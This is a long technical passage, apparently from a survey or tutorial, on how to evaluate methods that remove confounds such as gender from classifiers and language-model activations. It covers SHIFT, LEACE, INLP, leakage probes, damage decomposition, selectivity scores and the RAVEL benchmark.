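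The baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. A probe that read a single latent detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72. Causal editing, the test closest to confound removal, measures whether an edit changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The average score for changing the target attribute and preserving the others was 0.73 for the baselines and 0.72 for full training.

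The causal-editing result is less damaging than it sounds because it comes from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62 with the output directions completely frozen, and 0.63 with the encoder frozen. Training therefore did improve editing, though the frozen versions scored surprisingly well without it.

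Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. The earlier calculation with 32,768 random directions shows the same effect. An evaluator can control for this effect by running the whole removal method, including any ranking or inspection, on a frozen-decoder autoencoder of the same width and sparsity. If the biased classifier improves as much as it did with the original autoencoder, the gain came from having many directions to choose from.

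Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and nearly all of those recovered were among the most frequent. Gender should be an easy case for an autoencoder because pronouns are common in biographies, but a rarer confound might have no latent of its own.

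### Controls that are harder to beat

A control can also remove the same number of units that are expected to be useful. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a model that predicts patient deaths from clinical text. The researchers blocked latents related to artefacts in the records, and separately blocked the same number of latents related to mortality. Blocking the artefact latents improved both accuracy measures, while blocking the mortality latents made both worse. This shows that blocking that many latents doesn't always help. It doesn't show how much the choice of artefact latents mattered, because removing useful information was almost certain to hurt. A random set of the same size would have been a more neutral comparison.

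Shi and Zhao used such random sets for MinPI, deleting as many features at random as MinPI had deleted, with 30 draws for each of five seeds. On Madelon, MinPI removed an average of 43.6 out of 100 features and AUC rose by 0.0047, while the random deletions lowered it by 0.0732. On Abalone, a regression task scored by R², the score fell by 0.0056 with MinPI and by 0.0370 with random deletions. On the other four datasets, MinPI removed few or no features, so there was little to compare.

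Shi and Zhao also tried better-informed ways of choosing the same number of features to delete. One used SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Deleting the features with the lowest SHAP scores gave an AUC of 0.7985 on Madelon, compared with 0.7923 for MinPI. Across the six datasets, they found no significant difference between methods. MinPI's wide margin over random deletion therefore did not show that it was better than a simpler ranking. For the biography task, a comparable baseline would rank latents by how strongly their activation correlates with gendered words and ablate the top 55.

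### Curves and comparison at equal damage

A single budget can favour whichever method works best at that size, so an evaluator should plot benefit against budget for each method. Sizes of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 units, for example, cover a wide range with few measurements. The plot should also show the range of scores from matched random draws at each size. Benefit need not rise steadily with budget. In the Madelon run described above, removing 49 percent of the features worked better than removing 24 or 56 percent.

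Comparing methods at equal damage avoids having to decide how many neurons should count as equal to one latent. The evaluator sets a limit in advance, such as a one-point loss in clean-task accuracy, and finds each method's best result within that limit. The invented numbers below show how the conclusion can change.

| Units ablated | Latents: worst group | Latents: clean-task loss | Neurons: worst group | Neurons: clean-task loss |
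|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.2 | 27 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 75 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 80 | 3.0 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 9.0 | 79 | 1.0 |

When each method edits 50 units, the latents lead by 35 points. When each method can lose at most one point on the clean task, the neurons lead 79 to 75. The first comparison is more useful if the number of units matters, perhaps because a person must inspect each one. The second is better for finding the best classifier, and it can also include methods such as reweighting that have no units to count.

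A strict damage limit requires a lot of test data. If an edit breaks 15 correct answers and repairs 10 wrong ones on 500 test examples, the measured loss is one point with a standard error of one point, so the evaluator can't tell whether the edit is within the limit. With 5,000 examples and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. An edit that met the limit on the tuning split may exceed it on the test split, so the evaluator should report both benefit and damage on the test split.

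The reverse comparison holds the amount of removal constant and measures the damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results for grammatical relations come close to this. After erasure, a new probe identified the relations with 9.7 percent accuracy for INLP and 14.3 percent for both mean projection and LEACE, while always guessing the most common relation would score 11.4 percent. All three methods had therefore removed nearly everything a linear probe could find. Yet BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 8.7 percent after INLP, 79.5 percent after mean projection and 86.8 percent after LEACE. If BERT uses grammatical relations, any of the methods should reduce its accuracy somewhat, but that can't explain why accuracy was over 70 points lower after INLP than after the others.

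## Measuring how much of the confound's influence is gone

Removing gender information from a classifier's activations prevents the classifier from using it, but a classifier can also ignore gender information that is still there. An evaluator therefore has to test separately whether the edited classifier still uses gender and whether gender can still be read from the edited activations. The gender column in the running example measures only the first, because it counts how often the profession classifier's own answers match gender.

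### Accuracy in the four groups

Here, balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies in the four groups. On the balanced biography set, it equals ordinary accuracy. Many papers use the same term for the average of the accuracies for each label.

The gap between groups is the accuracy in the matching half minus the accuracy in the conflicting half. From the earlier formulas for M and C,

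M − C = 2G − 100,

where G is gender accuracy in percent. The gap on Pythia-70M is 74.8 points for the original classifier, 8.0 after SHIFT, 4.0 after SHIFT with retraining and −1.2 for the balanced-data oracle.

Gender can still affect a classifier when the gap is zero. If the classifier correctly labels 90 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men in both professions, each half averages 85 percent and the gap disappears. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of gender and profession shows the difference.

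### Changing only the confound

The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the classifier's answer changes when only the confound changes. For biographies, the evaluator writes two versions of each text, one with the gender that matches the profession in the biased set and one with the other gender. Let a be the share of biographies that the classifier gets right only in the matching version, and b the share that it gets right only in the conflicting version. With two possible answers,

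flip rate = a + b, and accuracy gap between versions = a − b.

If a is 12 percent and b is 5 percent, gender changes 17 percent of the answers but produces an accuracy gap of only 7 points between the groups. The flip rate therefore includes effects that cancel out in that gap.

Counting changed predictions misses any change in probability that doesn't cross the decision threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "nurse" from 0.95 to 0.60. The average change in probability includes these smaller changes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, measured this average on artificial sentences where length was the confound. It had a correlation of 0.83 with a score based on accuracy in the conflicting groups, so the two approaches largely agree on simple data.

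Both measures depend on the quality of the edited texts. Many counterfactual tests fill in short templates instead of editing real documents. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, by Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, criticises this practice. Even with real biographies, some answers may flip because the rewriting is clumsy. Changing the same number of neutral words in a second copy of each biography shows how many flips to expect from rewriting alone.

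In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use interventions to find which patterns in the data a model uses. In MultiNLI's sentence pairs, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but a classifier trained on these pairs may still ignore the word. A language model first proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Ravuru and Srivastava keep the patterns that reliably predict a label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the relationship between the two sentences. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

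Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used by a model if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than a set amount and the drop is significant in a paired t-test. They confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the language model BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. On a sentiment task they confirmed none, and debiasing against the unused patterns didn't help.

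When several patterns occur in one text, the default rewrite removes them together, and the procedure attributes the whole change to each pattern whose removal the program confirms. This weakens the evidence about individual patterns, because an effect could be attributed to a pattern that has no influence on the model. An evaluator with one known confound can avoid this by changing only that confound, and by using the same pairs of texts before and after applying the removal method.

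### The recovered fraction

Written as a formula, the recovered fraction is 0 for the biased model and 1 for the oracle:

R = (edited − biased) / (oracle − biased).

Karvonen and colleagues use this formula to score autoencoders. It gives the values below when applied to the Pythia-70M results of Marks and colleagues, with the balanced-data oracle.

| Method | R for mean accuracy | R for worst-group accuracy |
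|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.57 |

SHIFT's score for mean accuracy is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1 = 0.86. The feature skyline gets the same score because its mean accuracy is the same. Its worst-group score of 0.57 relies on the worst-group accuracy figure that is inconsistent with its averages. A negative score means that the edit lowered accuracy, as the neuron skyline did on Gemma-2-2B, where it scored −0.10 for mean accuracy and −0.17 for worst-group accuracy.

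SHIFT with retraining scores 31.2/31.1 on the mean, slightly above 1, but a difference of a tenth of a point is far too small to be meaningful. A method can beat its oracle, as deletion did earlier, even though Karvonen and colleagues describe the denominator as the "maximum possible improvement". A value well above 1 usually means the oracle is weak, since an edit can't remove more than all of the confound.

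The score becomes unstable when the biased model is already close to the oracle. Suppose the biased model scores 90 percent, the edited model 92 and the oracle 93, so R is 0.67. If the oracle had scored 92 instead, R would be 1. More generally, if each of the three accuracies has an independent standard error of s points and the gap between oracle and biased model is D points, the standard error of R is approximately

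(s/D) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²).

With s = 1 and R = 0.86, the standard error of R is 0.04 for the 31.1-point gap in the running example but 0.44 for a gap of 3 points. All three models are normally tested on the same examples, so their errors aren't independent. The evaluator can get a better estimate by drawing many random samples of the test examples with replacement and recomputing all three accuracies and R on each. If the resulting range for R covers most of the scale, the evaluator should report only the accuracies.

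The choice of oracle can change the score as much as the choice of method. The next table uses mean accuracy and takes its deletion results from *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*.

| Oracle | Its accuracy | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Neuron skyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, layer 4 | 93.0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.55 |
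| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The order of the methods is the same in every row. With a fixed biased model and oracle, R only rescales accuracy, so it can't change their ranking. R matters when comparing or averaging results across models and tasks, which requires the same kind of oracle for every result.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score that doesn't use the biased model as a baseline. The score is |1 − C/C*|, where C is the model's accuracy in the conflicting half and C* is the accuracy there of a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the confound. They train the clean classifier on examples with the same value of the confound, such as women's biographies only. With the balanced-data oracle as the clean classifier instead, the score is 0.74 for the original classifier, 0.10 after SHIFT and 0.03 after SHIFT with retraining. The score stays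 stable when the biased model is nearly as good as the oracle, but it ignores accuracy in the matching half.

### Present but unused

Suppose the activations for each biography consist of two numbers. The first, p, is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the second, g, is 2 for women and −2 for men. A classifier whose score is p gets every biography right and has a flip rate of zero. A probe can still identify everyone's gender perfectly from g, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

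Retraining the classifier on the biased set brings the whole problem back. That set contains only female nurses at (1, 2) and male professors at (−1, −2). Training that prefers small weights puts more weight on the larger number, so the score becomes proportional to p + 2g. A male nurse at (1, −2) then scores 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier calls him a professor.

If an edit had first shrunk g to 0.2 and −0.2, the retrained score would be proportional to p + 0.2g, and the male nurse would score 0.96. The classifier would label him correctly even though a probe could still read his gender perfectly. Retraining on biased data is therefore a useful test in itself, because it shows whether the remaining trace is strong enough for a new classifier to rely on. SHIFT passed this test on Pythia-70M, where the retrained probe's gender accuracy stayed close to 50 percent.

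The RoBERTa model that Orgad and colleagues trained on balanced biographies failed the same test because refitting its last layer restored most of the bias.

Leftover information about the confound may be harmless if the classifier stays fixed, but it is a risk if someone will retrain the classifier or share the activations. Sometimes the model should keep the information. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* reports that ablating selected latents in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. A probe that found gender in that model's activations after the edit would not be evidence that the edit had failed.

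### Testing for leakage

A leakage test trains a new probe to predict the confound from the edited activations, then scores it on examples not used to fit the probe or the edit. The probe has to be new because the edit may have deleted the direction used by a probe that guided it. That older probe would then give the same output for every input, even if other directions still contained information about the confound.

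The probe also needs training data in which the confound varies within each label. Suppose 90 percent of nurses are women, 90 percent of professors are men, and the two professions are equally common. A probe that detects only profession then predicts gender with 90 percent accuracy, even if the activations contain nothing else about gender. Balancing gender within each profession in the training data and scoring nurses and professors separately prevents this misleading result. The evaluator should also run the same probe on the unedited activations to measure how much the edit changed, and with shuffled gender labels to estimate chance accuracy.

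A linear probe alone can make a removal method look more successful than it is. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for reducing gender bias in word vectors. The first removed each neutral word's component along a gender direction, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The second trained the vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop.

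Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the direction of that bias and tested it on the rest. It was 88.9 percent accurate on the first set of vectors and 96.5 percent on the second, compared with 98.3 and 98.7 percent without debiasing. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without labels, and the clusters matched gender 92.5 and 85.6 percent of the time. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

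These were the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so the figures overstate how easily one could predict gender from a typical word's vector. The experiment also tests only what information the vectors contain. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a classifier of job applications would have ample opportunity to pick up the remaining cues, but they didn't train one.

The test should therefore include a nonlinear probe, but how much its result matters depends on what uses the activations. Nonlinear traces of the confound matter much less if the activations feed only into a linear classifier than if they come from the middle of a network, where later layers may decode those traces.

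### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE is one of the erasure methods in the amnesic probing comparison. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the average activation vector is the same for every value of a concept. The second is that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, for any convex loss, including the usual loss for logistic regression.

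One direction of the proof shows that, for a convex loss, a linear predictor of gender can't beat a constant answer if the women's and men's average activation vectors are equal. The predictor's average loss over the women is at least its loss at their average vector, and the same holds for the men. Since the predictor gives the same answer at both averages, its total loss is at least that of giving that answer for everyone. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations.

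One limit of the guarantee is that it concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose that along some direction every man's activation is 0, while 90 percent of women are at 1 and 10 percent are at −9. Both groups average 0, but with equal numbers of men and women, a threshold at 0.5 classifies gender correctly 95 percent of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this threshold, because its best fit is a constant.

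The guarantee also applies only to linear predictors and only on the data used to fit the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both limits with four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A chance-level score from a linear probe on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the erasure worked, because the proof guarantees that score.

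A less obvious limit is that LEACE equalises averages over the whole population, not within each label. In the professions example above, 90 percent of nurses are female and 90 percent of professors are male. Suppose that a profession score averages 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Women then average 0.8 and men −0.8. To make these averages equal while keeping nurses and professors 2 points apart within each gender, every woman's score has to fall by 0.8 and every man's has to rise by 0.8.

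| Group | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.8 |
| Female professors | −1 | −1.8 |
| Male professors | −1 | −0.2 |

Both genders now have an average score of zero, but anyone who knows the profession can now tell gender from the score, which they couldn't before. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the label and the confound are correlated, no edit can equalise the averages of the confound's groups both overall and within each label while keeping a linear signal for the label.

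He and colleagues found the problem in hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the activations predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, which looks safe by comparison. But when the attacker also knew the diagnosis and the comparison was only between patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit but still far above chance.

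Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations on the biographies, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women, combined over the occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The same limit probably explains this increase. Gender was no longer linearly predictable overall, but differences within an occupation could remain for the new classifier to use.

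### When the probe finds the wrong direction

Many removal methods train a probe to predict the confound, then delete the information it uses. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a probe can also use the wanted feature, even when the confound alone would give it perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that the wanted feature also predicts the confound on the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary.

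A small example shows the mechanism. Let p be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and let g be 1 for women and −1 for men. If the training examples near the boundary are female nurses and male professors, a gender probe that reads g alone separates them by a distance of 2. A probe that reads p and g equally separates them by 2√2, about 2.8, so training that favours a wide margin prefers the mixture. Deleting that direction from an activation (p, g) leaves

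((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2).

After the edit, a classifier that had used only p uses (p − g)/2, which depends on gender as much as on profession. The edit has made a fair classifier unfair, because it now gives a male nurse a score of 1 and a female nurse a score of 0. Both remaining numbers are multiples of p − g, so if the method fits a second probe and deletes its direction too, both become zero.

Kumar and colleagues saw both effects in practice. They trained classifiers that didn't use the confound and then applied INLP, the repeated probe-and-delete method from amnesic probing. A good method would have left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the confound, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On the artificial sentences, where the task label and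 the confound agreed 80 percent of the time, they stopped when task accuracy began to fall. By then, changing the confound moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP was applied.

Similar failures occur in adversarial training, which trains a model to defeat a confound probe while it learns the task. Two sets of activations can defeat the probe equally well even though only one is free of the confound, and the one that still contains the confound may separate the task labels by a wider margin.

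These results suggest an easy control for any removal method. The evaluator trains a classifier on data in which the confound is constant, confirms that the classifier's flip rate is close to zero, and then applies the method with the same settings as in the main experiment. If the flip rate rises, the method has introduced the reliance it was supposed to remove.

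## Measuring damage to what should have been kept

An edit that removes a classifier's reliance on gender should make it less accurate on biased data, because the classifier can no longer use gender to get answers right. Evaluators often mistakenly count this whole drop in accuracy as damage, which makes them favour edits that leave the confound in place.

### Splitting the loss

The input-removal oracle separates the wanted part of the loss from the unwanted part. On any test set,

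original − edited = (original − oracle) + (oracle − edited),

where each term is an accuracy. The difference between original and oracle is the price of giving up the confound, which even a perfect edit has to pay. The difference between oracle and edited model estimates collateral damage, if the oracle is sound. The equation holds for any oracle, so a bad one causes no visible error. It only moves points from one part to the other.

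*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* gives the deletion probe's accuracy only for the whole balanced set and its worst group. The table therefore uses the balanced-data oracle of Marks and colleagues, with accuracies for each half calculated from their published figures. All numbers are percentage points.

| Model and method | Original − edited, matching half | Price of giving up gender | Oracle − edited, matching half | Oracle − edited, conflicting half |
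|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 6.8 | 6.9 | −0.1 | 9.1 |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT with retraining | 4.2 | 6.9 | −2.7 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-70M, neuron skyline | 0.6 | 6.9 | −6.3 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 22.1 | 4.0 | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT with retraining | 2.2 | 4.0 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining lost 22.1 points in the matching half. No longer using gender explains 4.0 of those points, which leaves 18.1 as apparent damage. Retraining the probe removed nearly all of that damage.

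The neuron skyline's estimated damage in the matching half is negative (−6.3 points) because the edit left much of the model's reliance on gender in place, and relying on gender still led to right answers there. In the conflicting half, the same reliance leads to wrong answers and makes the damage look larger than it is. If the true damage is similar in both halves, it lies between the two estimates. That range is narrow for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B (18.1 to 19.9) but too wide to be useful for the neuron skyline. The decomposition therefore works only for edits that have removed most of the confound's influence, and an evaluator should check that first.

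Any flaw in the oracle, such as leftover proxies or broken sentences, also affects the estimate. For SHIFT without retraining on Pythia-70M, the estimate on the balanced set is 5.2 points when the oracle is the deletion probe at layer 1, but −2.0 points when it is the one at layer 4.

### Testing on inputs without the confound

A more direct test, which needs no oracle, is to run the original and edited models on inputs that don't contain the confound and compare their answers. The edit has nothing to remove from these inputs, so the answers should stay the same. For biographies, the evaluator deletes the gendered words from the test texts, or replaces "she" and "he" with "they", without changing either model. The damage is the drop in clean-task accuracy from the original model to the edited one. Altering the texts may make both models less accurate, but both are tested on the same texts,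 so the comparison is still fair.

Accuracy alone can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the original and edited models each classify 850 of 1,000 biographies correctly when gendered words are removed, but the edit changed 60 answers from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The edit has then altered 12 percent of the answers on text that contains no gendered words. The evaluator should report the share of changed answers alongside accuracy, and preferably the average change in probability too.

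Latents that respond only to gendered words are inactive on text with those words removed, so if SHIFT changes any answers on that text, it must have ablated latents that also respond to something else. Setting neurons to their averages or erasing a direction usually alters the activations even on that text, so those edits are more likely to fail this test by changing answers.

Removing a latent that responds to "mother" as well as "she" will change some answers even on text stripped only of pronouns. Those changes may be wanted, which the evaluator can check by reading a sample of the biographies whose answers changed. Retraining the probe can also hide damage to the activations. The original probe may have learned so little about professional wording that it does badly on stripped text, so a retrained probe can score higher even on damaged activations. A new probe fitted to the unedited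 activations of the stripped training texts is a fairer baseline, though this brings back the input-removal oracle.

The evaluator can also keep the inputs intact and change the model, applying the removal method to a classifier trained without the confound. The results of Kumar and colleagues suggested this control. Because the classifier does not rely on the confound, any accuracy it loses from the removal is damage.

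### What else to test

Because professors and nurses are so easy to tell apart, the evaluator should also test abilities that are progressively further from that task.

The nearest things to check are harder versions of the task, such as classifying short biographies or distinguishing professions with similar vocabulary, like nurse and physician. Related attributes of the same input come next. An edit meant to remove gender might also remove a person's age, nationality or seniority, since these appear in the same kinds of phrases. The evaluator trains a probe for each attribute on the unedited activations and checks whether its predictions change after the edit.

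Removing a spurious feature can also damage legitimate uses of the same concept. A model that no longer uses gender to guess professions should still work out whom "her" refers to. Losing the concept can even make bias worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained to follow human values. Such models often appear unbiased when asked directly but still produce stereotypes in word-association tasks. The researchers found that the training increased this implicit bias, which they attribute to reduced awareness of race.

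The broadest test is of general ability, usually measured by language-modelling loss, which is the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token in ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss (in natural logarithms) raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent. Loss is sensitive to small disturbances but gives little indication of which ability has suffered. Standard benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, are less sensitive but easier to interpret.

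Not every evaluation needs all these tests. In the SHIFT experiment, the ablated copy of the language model only feeds a single probe, so it doesn't need to be able to write text. But general ability matters a great deal if someone edits the weights of a model that people use for many purposes. The evaluator should choose the tests before seeing any results, because if twenty abilities are unaffected, about one will still show a significant change at the 5 percent level by chance.

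### Damage to one group

An average can stay the same or improve while one group does much worse. Removing a spurious feature can cause this even when nothing else is damaged. In a second version of Khani and Liang's small linear example, the label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the wanted features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0.

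A model trained with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and a model trained without it predicts 2z₁. For people who differ only in z₂, the model with s is exactly right, and the model without s is off by 2 for each unit of z₂. For people who differ only in z₃, the model with s is off by 4 per unit, and the model without s is off by 2. If the two groups are equally large and equally varied, deleting s halves the average squared error, from 8 to 4 per unit of variance, even though it introduces errors for the people who differ in z₂.

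The loss from giving up the confound therefore varies by group, so the evaluator has to repeat the decomposition for each one. An evaluator who compared the edited model with the original would attribute to the edit losses that deletion would also have caused. The relevant groups may differ from the four combinations of label and confound. For example, if an edit ablates latents that respond to foreign names, it will reduce accuracy for people with foreign names, and none of the four accuracies will measure that loss separately.

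### Combining removal and damage in one score

Papers often combine removal and damage into a single selectivity score. Let r be the share of the confound's influence that an edit removes, and d the share of some wanted ability that it destroys. The table compares three ways of combining r and d for three invented edits.

| Edit | r | d | Difference, r − d | Ratio, r/d | Harmonic mean of r and 1 − d |
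|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.198 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.87 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

The **difference** is easy to understand, but it gives a point of removal the same weight as a point of lost ability. Here the strong edit scores slightly higher. If the evaluator weights lost ability more than 1.2 times as heavily as removal, the moderate edit scores higher. Targeted Probe Perturbation, a published benchmark score for sparse autoencoders, is also a difference.

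The ratio favours the cautious edit, even though that edit leaves four fifths of the problem in place. It is also unstable when damage is near zero. If d were 0.001 on a slightly different test sample instead of 0.002, the ratio would double to 200. If the edit repaired as many answers as it broke, d would be zero and the ratio undefined. Few test sets are large enough to measure damage of 0.2 percent, so a very high ratio usually reflects noise.

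The **harmonic mean** of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b), and it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has r = 0 and 1 − d = 1, so its harmonic mean is 0, while its ordinary average is 0.5. Like the difference, though, the harmonic mean treats incomplete removal and lost ability as equally serious, which is an implicit value judgement.

A **damage limit fixed in advance** makes the judgement explicit. The moderate edit is best under a limit of 5 percent, but only the cautious one qualifies under a limit of 1 percent. *AbsTopK* (2025) applies such a limit when making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge (unlearning). It clamps selected latents to negative values and reports the strongest forgetting that kept accuracy on MMLU above 0.99. That figure is presumably relative to questions the unedited model could answer, because small models get many MMLU questions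 wrong.

A limit suits practical decisions better than the other scores, because whoever deploys the model usually knows how much loss they can tolerate. But it treats nearly identical results very differently when they fall on opposite sides of the limit. Evaluators should report r and d alongside whichever score they choose, so that readers can weigh them differently.

### Another meaning of "selectivity"

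The word "selectivity" has an unrelated meaning in research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own capacity to learn. They therefore also trained the probe on a control task with random labels. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the definition as

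selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy but also learns random labels with 90 percent accuracy has a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging. Selectivity describes a probe rather than an edit, so it can't show whether an edit spared other abilities, but it is useful for choosing the probes that test for damage.

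### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the others

RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for language models that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing related ones. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, or an occupation's typical duty, industry, workplace and gender bias.

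The test swaps part of a model's activations. Suppose a method is meant to find the subspace that represents a city's continent. The evaluator asks the model which continent Paris is in, and replaces the activations in that subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The evaluator then makes the same replacement while the model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Paris. The model should still answer "French".

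Two scores measure these requirements. Let A be the target attribute.

- Cause(A) is the share of prompts about A for which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- Iso(A), for isolation, is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays correct, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Iso(A))/2.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama2-7B, using each method's best layer. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent for some of the methods.

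| Method | Entities not seen in training | Prompts not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns a subspace by trying replacements and adjusting the subspace until the model gives the desired new answer. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version that also trains the subspace to keep the other answers unchanged. Methods trained on such replacements did best, which is unsurprising because the test consists of replacements.

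An unedited model would get a Disentangle score of about 50. Huang and colleagues generally kept only the prompts that the model already answered correctly, so without an edit the Iso score would be near 100 and the Cause score near 0, and the Disentangle score is their average. By this measure, the sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than no edit. A harmonic mean would have given the unedited model a score near zero.

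The autoencoder's result may not hold for autoencoders in general. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 sentences per entity type, and its imperfect reconstruction changes the model's activations even before any replacement. *SAEBench* (2025), a later suite of tests for autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL that learns from examples which latents to transfer. Using that suite, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average 0.717, for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. The model and the method of choosing latents both differ from the original test, so the rise from 0.49 doesn't measure progress in autoencoders.

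Huang and colleagues also found that replacing more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, the same trade-off between removal and damage as in other edits. The trade-off also appears in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause but only 0.001 for the average of Cause and Iso, so Iso must have moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction each time. A small difference in Cause between two methods may therefore show only that one happened to edit more heavily. Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference in Cause between two single runs at 0.075.

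Huang and colleagues could not separate some attributes. When they trained DAS to change a city's country, the language changed too, and latitude and longitude were similarly linked. Multi-task training didn't solve this, and all five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs. Language and continent, however, could be separated. A low isolation score may therefore reflect how the model organises its knowledge, in which case changing the method would not fix it.

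It isn't always clear that a model should represent two attributes separately. If Paris moved to Japan, its people might well speak Japanese, so changing the city's country could reasonably change its language too. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* objects that RAVEL takes a position on which concepts should be separate units in a language model. An evaluator who uses RAVEL's method to test the removal of a confound should list the attributes that must survive and give a reason for each.

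### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

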